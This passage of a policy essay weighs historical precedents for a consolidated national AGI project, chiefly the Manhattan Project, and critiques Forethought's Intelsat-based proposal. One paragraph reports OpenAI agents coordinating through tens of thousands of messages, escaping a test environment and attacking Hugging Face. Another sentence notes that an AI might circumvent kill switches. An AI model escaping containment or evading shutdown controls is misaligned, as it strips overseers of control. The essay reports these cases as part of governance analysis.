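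Countries that stayed out but followed the rules would get cheap access to some of the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

The proposal draws heavily on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. It signed interim agreements with its allies in 1964, and Intelsat had global coverage by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

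| | Intelsat's interim agreements, 1964 | Forethought's AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Votes needed for major decisions | The US plus 12.5% | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who manages or does the work | COMSAT, an American company, managed it | One or more AI companies develop AGI |
| Permanent agreement | Members had to negotiate one later; it took effect in 1973 | Due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |

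In Forethought's project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and decide most questions by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the votes between them, which would bring the founders' total to 67%, just enough for a two-thirds majority.

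The two-thirds rule has a weakness, however. Companies could buy much of the remaining equity but wouldn't get votes. If they bought 22% and those votes disappeared, the United States would have 52 of the 78 votes left, exactly two-thirds. The rule about founders would still let the other founders block a decision, but the draft treaty leaves it out. Forethought expects many of the draft's details to be wrong, and this one would be easy to fix.

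Voting rules won't help if the United States ignores them. Forethought would therefore put half the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

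This is the best answer to the enforcement problem in any of these designs, because it gives people outside the American government a physical way to stop the project. But American soldiers could surround the data centres in the United States, and the project's AI might find a way around the switches. A model also has to be decrypted, at least inside the chips, before anyone can use it, and the host government might be able to copy it then. Hackers could also target any of the nine governments with kill switches.

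Under Intelsat's permanent agreements, COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition period, and the American share of votes fell to a maximum of 40%. American negotiators had expected to lose some control because they knew their technological lead would shrink. AGI could instead greatly widen America's lead, and by the time a permanent agreement was due, the United States might no longer need its allies' money, chips or consent. The allies would have to secure their share of control before the project succeeded, and be willing to shut it down if an American president tried to take that share away.

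## Do the Manhattan Project and other precedents support consolidation?

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a government can build something new very quickly if it puts money, materials and authority in one place. It is much weaker evidence for merging AI companies, because no companies were building atomic bombs before it began. Most of the other projects people cite are weak evidence for the same reason. Several projects they seldom mention either failed or began with a mistaken belief about the rival.

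To support consolidation in AI, a past project should have had a similar goal, since a method for building one device may not suit a technology that companies improve every month. Its rival should have been about as close behind as China is, and about as able to respond. The project should also have succeeded because it concentrated its resources, not just because it had more money or a weak opponent. This last condition is the hardest to establish, because there is rarely a second country that spent the same money on competing teams to compare it with.

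### One command for the atomic bomb

The American bomb programme began as scattered research with very little money. President Franklin Roosevelt heard in October 1939 about Albert Einstein's letter warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By the following spring, his uranium committee had allocated just $6,000, for graphite, according to Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I*.

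The Army joined in 1942 and at first made little difference. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes how the first Army director delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted. Nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the scientists and the Army, and the project had trouble getting scarce materials. On September 17 the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had acted to get the site and secured the project a higher priority for materials.

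This is the best evidence in the project's history for a single command, because the scientists and the enemy were the same before and after Groves arrived. But Groves fixed a confused chain of command inside one programme, whereas a government that merged OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be combining organisations that already work.

Groves got almost anything he asked for. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the project's magnets. By the end of the war, the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were using a seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. The project cost about $2.2 billion, more than four times the $500 million itemised in the plan Roosevelt approved in December 1942.

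Private companies built and ran most of the Manhattan Project's plants. DuPont took charge of producing plutonium for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, promised to leave the bomb business after the war, and offered its patents to the government. It could accept these terms because it had no existing bomb business to lose, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up their main product on similar terms.

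DuPont also continued to use its own judgement. It built the first large reactor at Hanford, Washington, with many extra fuel tubes, although some scientists thought this was too cautious. In September 1944 the reactor kept shutting down because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons that sustained the reaction. The engineers solved the problem by using the extra tubes.

### Several routes to a bomb

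A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate. In 1942 the scientists were considering three ways to separate it: pushing uranium gas through a barrier with millions of holes per square inch (gaseous diffusion), spinning the gas in centrifuges, or using giant magnets to sort the atoms by weight. They could also make plutonium, another bomb material, in a reactor. The committee in charge couldn't tell which of the four methods was best, so in May it recommended pursuing them all as fast as possible.

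The project's leaders dropped centrifuges that November because the parts kept failing, though centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. A committee of scientists also considered using only the magnets, until the chemist James Conant talked them out of it. The remaining methods all had serious problems. Magnet coils shorted out, and for a long time nobody could make a good enough barrier for the gas. In July 1944 the scientists gave up on firing one piece of plutonium into another, because the pieces would have melted before they met. They had to rely on implosion, initially a low priority, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium from all sides.

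One solution came from outside the project. The physicist Philip Abelson was enriching uranium for the Navy by another method, thermal diffusion, as part of research into nuclear power for submarines. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb programme, and two of the programme's leaders had decided in 1942 that Abelson's method would take too long. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested that Groves reconsider the method. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 separation columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. Oak Ridge eventually enriched its uranium using thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and magnets together.

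The Manhattan Project therefore concentrated command and money but pursued several technical methods at once, and it benefited from one that only a separate programme had kept developing. A single AI project could also pursue several methods, but its leaders would have to keep paying for ideas they thought unpromising. The leaders of the bomb programme, though very able, had failed to do that with Abelson's method.

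### The German bomb that never came

The scientists who called for the project had good reason to fear Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. But in 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale effort, partly because they didn't expect a bomb in time to affect the war. Gosling writes that the Germans were "little nearer" to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies remained afraid until 1944, when the Alsos mission investigated German research.

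By August 1944 Groves thought Germany might surrender before a bomb was ready, which would make Japan the likely target. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos after learning there was no German bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

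Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Its later history is a more worrying precedent for AI. Congress might create an AGI project because it feared a Chinese one, then learn that no Chinese project existed. By then the American project would have thousands of staff, expensive sites and powerful supporters, so it would probably continue.

The German case may support centralising intelligence rather than AI development. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that American intelligence on the German bomb was very successful because Groves controlled all of it. Houghton blames the later failure to predict the Soviet bomb on the government's decision to dismantle that system after the war. If he is right, the West could follow Groves's example and put one office in charge of finding out what China is doing.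 That would cost far less than merging Western AI companies, and it could prevent a merger based on a mistaken view of China's efforts.

### How long the monopoly lasted

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from the first American test on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, so the monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, about eight times as long as the West's present lead in AI.

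Spying helped shorten the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed nuclear information to the Soviet Union from 1942 until 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, includes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that even with security as strong as at Los Alamos, the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. If he is right, a project that put off its safety work until just before it built powerful AI would have very little time to do it.

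American officials badly misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In July 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950. It repeated this forecast five days before the first Soviet test. The National Security Archive blames strict Soviet secrecy and analysts who were preoccupied with Moscow's broader intentions. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) reports that President Harry Truman announced the test on September 23, 1949.

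### What the monopoly achieved

The United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarises the historian David Holloway's finding that the country had nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Military planners thought they needed about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), and the armed forces lacked teams to assemble the few they had. Stalin knew from Fuchs how small the stockpile was. He expected American threats, so he took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that the bomb wouldn't intimidate him. Washington never worked out a clear strategy for using its advantage to win concessions.

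The monopoly may still have made Stalin more cautious. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but he didn't shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and some scholars partly credit American nuclear weapons for his restraint. Deterring a war is a benefit, but it is much less than the lasting dominance that people fear the first country to build AGI would gain.

The United States also tried to use its nuclear lead to secure an agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, every country would have surrendered the technology to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to make American superiority permanent. The same research argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. These findings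 count against Aschenbrenner's hope that China would accept a deal once an American victory was clear.

A lead in AI could be more useful than a lead in bombs, though. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946, partly because the materials for them took enormous factories to make. It could copy a superintelligence onto every suitable chip it owned within days. China could do the same if it stole the model, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and factories after Fuchs gave it information.

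### How AI differs from the bomb

In 1942 plutonium had no commercial market, so no company would have built the Hanford reactors by itself, and the government had to create the industry. AI developers already have customers and investors, so a national project would take over an industry that is growing quickly without it.

Companies' dependence on investors could also make a national project harder to start or stop. Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is political economy. A colleague of his pointed out that winding down the Manhattan Project wouldn't have caused a stock market crash. A president who took over the leading AI companies, or told them to stop, would have to worry about the effect on their lenders and shareholders.

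Everyone who saw the test on July 16, 1945, knew that the bomb worked. AGI may have no such moment, so politicians could struggle to decide when an AGI project had finished.

The Manhattan Project could also be kept secret in a way that an AI project couldn't. Oak Ridge became the fifth-largest town in Tennessee, yet many people who worked on the bomb only learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Gosling thinks secrecy gave Groves a great advantage, because it let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Satellites could see an AI project's data centres, so voters would argue about the project from the start and China would know roughly how big it was.

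Some defenders of the Manhattan Project comparison accept that AI is different. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to the huge infrastructure that both efforts require and to the Army's experience of protecting the bomb programme from spies. But it notes that AI developers work from known mathematics and model designs, whereas the scientists of the 1940s worked in secluded laboratories. Guards and vetting can't protect ideas that researchers have already published, although they could protect a finished model.

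### Gibbons's criticism and the best defence

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One of her examples compares the president, who alone can order the launch of American nuclear weapons, with the few individuals in AI whose decisions could also harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while the heads of AI companies answer mainly to investors.

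Gibbons also compares how people guard the two technologies. The Pentagon tries to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under its control, which it calls "surety", while AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as possible. She cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Before escaping their test environment, the agents formed teams and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. She doubts that anyone could control advanced AI as reliably as the military controls its warheads. She wants stricter test environments, rules that cover every developer, and perhaps delays before companies release more capable models.

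A supporter of consolidation could use both of Gibbons's points, since a state project would answer to an elected president and wouldn't need to sell its models. But control of AGI might weaken the limits she lists on presidential power. She also thinks oversight of several companies is better than trusting any one person.

Hatz makes the best defence of nuclear analogies. She argues that critics are wrong to dismiss the analogies just because AI and nuclear weapons are so different. Nuclear history provides warnings about failed policies, examples of ambitious plans that serious people once considered, and useful concepts such as deterrence. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI can be useful.

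This is a good defence of studying the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't support copying it. Hatz says these uses of history don't require the close similarity needed to justify transferring a policy directly from one field to the other. Consolidation would be such a transfer, so it does require that similarity.

People also draw different lessons from the Manhattan Project. In Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024), a Chinese government researcher concluded that governments should concentrate people and money on major technological challenges. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them better than the United States. A government could provide both without merging companies.

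### Apollo

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo moon programme as a model. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They fear that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI. They point out that nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. Like Dean Ball, they worry that a construction contest would suit China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

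Their own programme would be public and civilian, and it doesn't include merging the AI companies. It would help small businesses adopt AI and pay for safety research and new power stations. It would also fund alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, in case China found a better one first.

These are sensible ideas, but they have little to do with how NASA reached the moon. NASA planned the programme centrally, and its contractors built what it ordered. Apollo was also openly a race. President Kennedy chose the moon largely because it was a distant enough goal for the United States to overtake the Soviet Union, which had reached space first.

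The actual history of Apollo supports concentration better than Chessen and Martell's account of it. The Soviet Union divided its lunar work between rival design bureaus, whose chiefs quarrelled over rockets and fuel, and all four test flights of its N1 moon rocket failed. The United States was more centralised and won, but it also started its landing programme earlier and spent much more, so it is hard to know how much centralisation contributed. The Soviet bureaus were also competing for official favour, while American AI companies compete for customers who can tell whether a product works.

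The prize was also different. Winning the moon race brought the United States great prestige, but the Soviet Union remained a superpower. And the landing gave the race a clear finish line.

Another suggested model is the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral prefers it to any comparison with nuclear weapons. The project sped up once it had a competitor. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced that a private company, soon named Celera, would finish first, and the public project brought its deadlines forward.

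### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, is a better model than the Manhattan Project or Apollo for a government that wants speed. The United States began it in May 2020 and eventually committed well over $10 billion. It backed six main vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies, and paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December.

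The companies stayed separate, which mattered because several of the vaccine candidates did badly. Sanofi and GSK had to redesign theirs, and American regulators never authorised AstraZeneca's. If six vaccines each had an independent one-in-three chance of succeeding quickly, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%. A merged team working on a single vaccine would have needed a 91% chance of quick success to match that.

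Pfizer, which made the first authorised vaccine with the German company BioNTech, refused government money for development. Its chief executive said he wanted to free its scientists from bureaucracy. The company did accept a $1.95 billion order that the government would pay for only if the vaccine succeeded.

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed a similar programme for AI in the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The government would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power, protect companies from spies and fund a few ambitious projects. Laye drew on a workshop where forecasters and policy experts strongly doubted that the government could directly manage a large AI project, because the talent was already in private companies.

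His target was an AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one. He was certain that the right effort could produce it within a year. The government never tried his plan, so nobody knows whether he was right. In October 2026, 15 months later, METR's estimate for Anthropic was closer to two years of progress in one.

The comparison with vaccines has limits. China might speed up in response to a Western AI project, while a virus doesn't react to a vaccine programme. Regulators could also use clinical trials to decide whether a vaccine was safe before most people took it, and nobody has an equally good test for AGI. But Warp Speed did get the benefits of public money without depending on a single vaccine.

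### The missile gap

The United States badly overestimated Soviet missile strength in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, a secret report to President Dwight Eisenhower warned that the Soviets could soon be far ahead in missiles. Some officials forecast that they would have hundreds within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

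In 1961 American officials learned from satellite photographs and other intelligence that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, perhaps as few as four. The United States had about 40 and had already sped up its own programmes. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The fear of falling behind had helped to start an expansion that continued long after officials learned the gap was imaginary, much as the bomb project continued after Germany's defeat.

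The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. AI companies and their investors also have reasons to exaggerate China's progress. However, American analysts can judge China's AI much better than they could judge Soviet missiles, because they can download and test many of the best Chinese models. They could still be wrong about secret models or Beijing's plans.

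Governments can also underestimate a rival, as happened with the Soviet atomic bomb, so they can't correct for this problem just by assuming that a rival is weaker than it looks. They could instead decide in advance what evidence would justify starting or ending a merger.

### Fifth Generation and SEMATECH

The goal of Japan's Fifth Generation project was much closer to AGI than an atomic bomb is. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry set up an institute to build a new kind of computer that could reason, understand language and draw on large stores of knowledge. Eight leading electronics companies lent it researchers. The project spent roughly $400 million over ten years.

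The institute built working machines but had almost no commercial success. It had bet on specialised computers that ran programs written as logical rules. Ordinary chips improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy special ones, and AI later advanced mainly by learning from data. Japan's companies also kept most of their own research outside the project, so it did not fully test a merger, but it does show how a government can organise an entire national effort around the wrong idea.

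Japan's project achieved little, but other countries took the threat seriously and sped up their own work. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that Japan might dominate computing. The US military began a programme that spent about $1 billion on AI and advanced computing over the next decade, and Britain started its own programme.

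SEMATECH is a closer parallel to pooling American AI companies, because its members were competitors in an industry that was losing ground to a foreign rival. Fourteen American chip companies founded it in 1987 to improve manufacturing after Japan had overtaken the United States. The Pentagon paid about half its budget, roughly $100 million a year.

SEMATECH's members didn't want to share their best manufacturing methods with one another, so it concentrated on helping the companies that supplied them all with chipmaking equipment. The American industry regained the lead in worldwide sales in the early 1990s. SEMATECH probably helped, but nobody can say by how much, because the industry also benefited from a trade agreement with Japan, the success of Intel's processors, and South Korean competition that hurt Japanese memory makers.

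Sematech did save its members some duplicated work. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership reduced companies' research and development spending by about 9%. This supports the case for sharing things that every AI developer needs and none wants to keep secret, such as defences against theft. It gives less reason to expect that OpenAI and Anthropic would willingly share their best training methods.

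### Why success stories mislead

People usually illustrate the case for a national project with the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but successes alone can't show how often concentration works. If 20 governments each concentrated their resources on a new technology and four succeeded, someone who studied only those four would find concentration in every success and miss the 80% failure rate. To judge whether concentration works better than competition, they would also need to know how often competing teams succeeded.

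Large concentrated efforts in the United States have also failed. Between 1946 and 1961, the country spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which never flew under nuclear power. Few people cite that project as a model. Competing companies developed the personal computer industry and most of today's leading AI models.

Tooze thinks people choose historical comparisons partly for comfort. They invoke the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they remember that the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war, which no one could have known in 1950.

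A fair list would contain many more cases than the six below, and concentration might have a better or worse record across them. None of the six involved a government merging several private companies that already led the world.

| Case | Rival | Concentration | Result | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany, much weaker than feared | One command, several technical routes | Bomb in 1945, monopoly for four years | Keep several methods alive, and check that the rival is racing |
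| Apollo | Soviet Union, ahead at first | One agency with many contractors | Moon landing in 1969 | Central planning can work for a clear goal |
| Operation Warp Speed | A virus | Public money, separate companies | Two vaccines within a year | Fund competitors instead of merging them |
| Missile gap | Soviet Union, greatly overestimated | More money for several missile programmes | A large build-up against an imaginary lead | Verify the threat before responding |
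| Fifth Generation | American computer companies | One institute with borrowed researchers | Working machines, few customers | One plan can be the wrong plan |
| SEMATECH | Japanese chipmakers | Partial pooling by competitors | Industry recovered, for several reasons | Rivals share common tools more readily than secrets |
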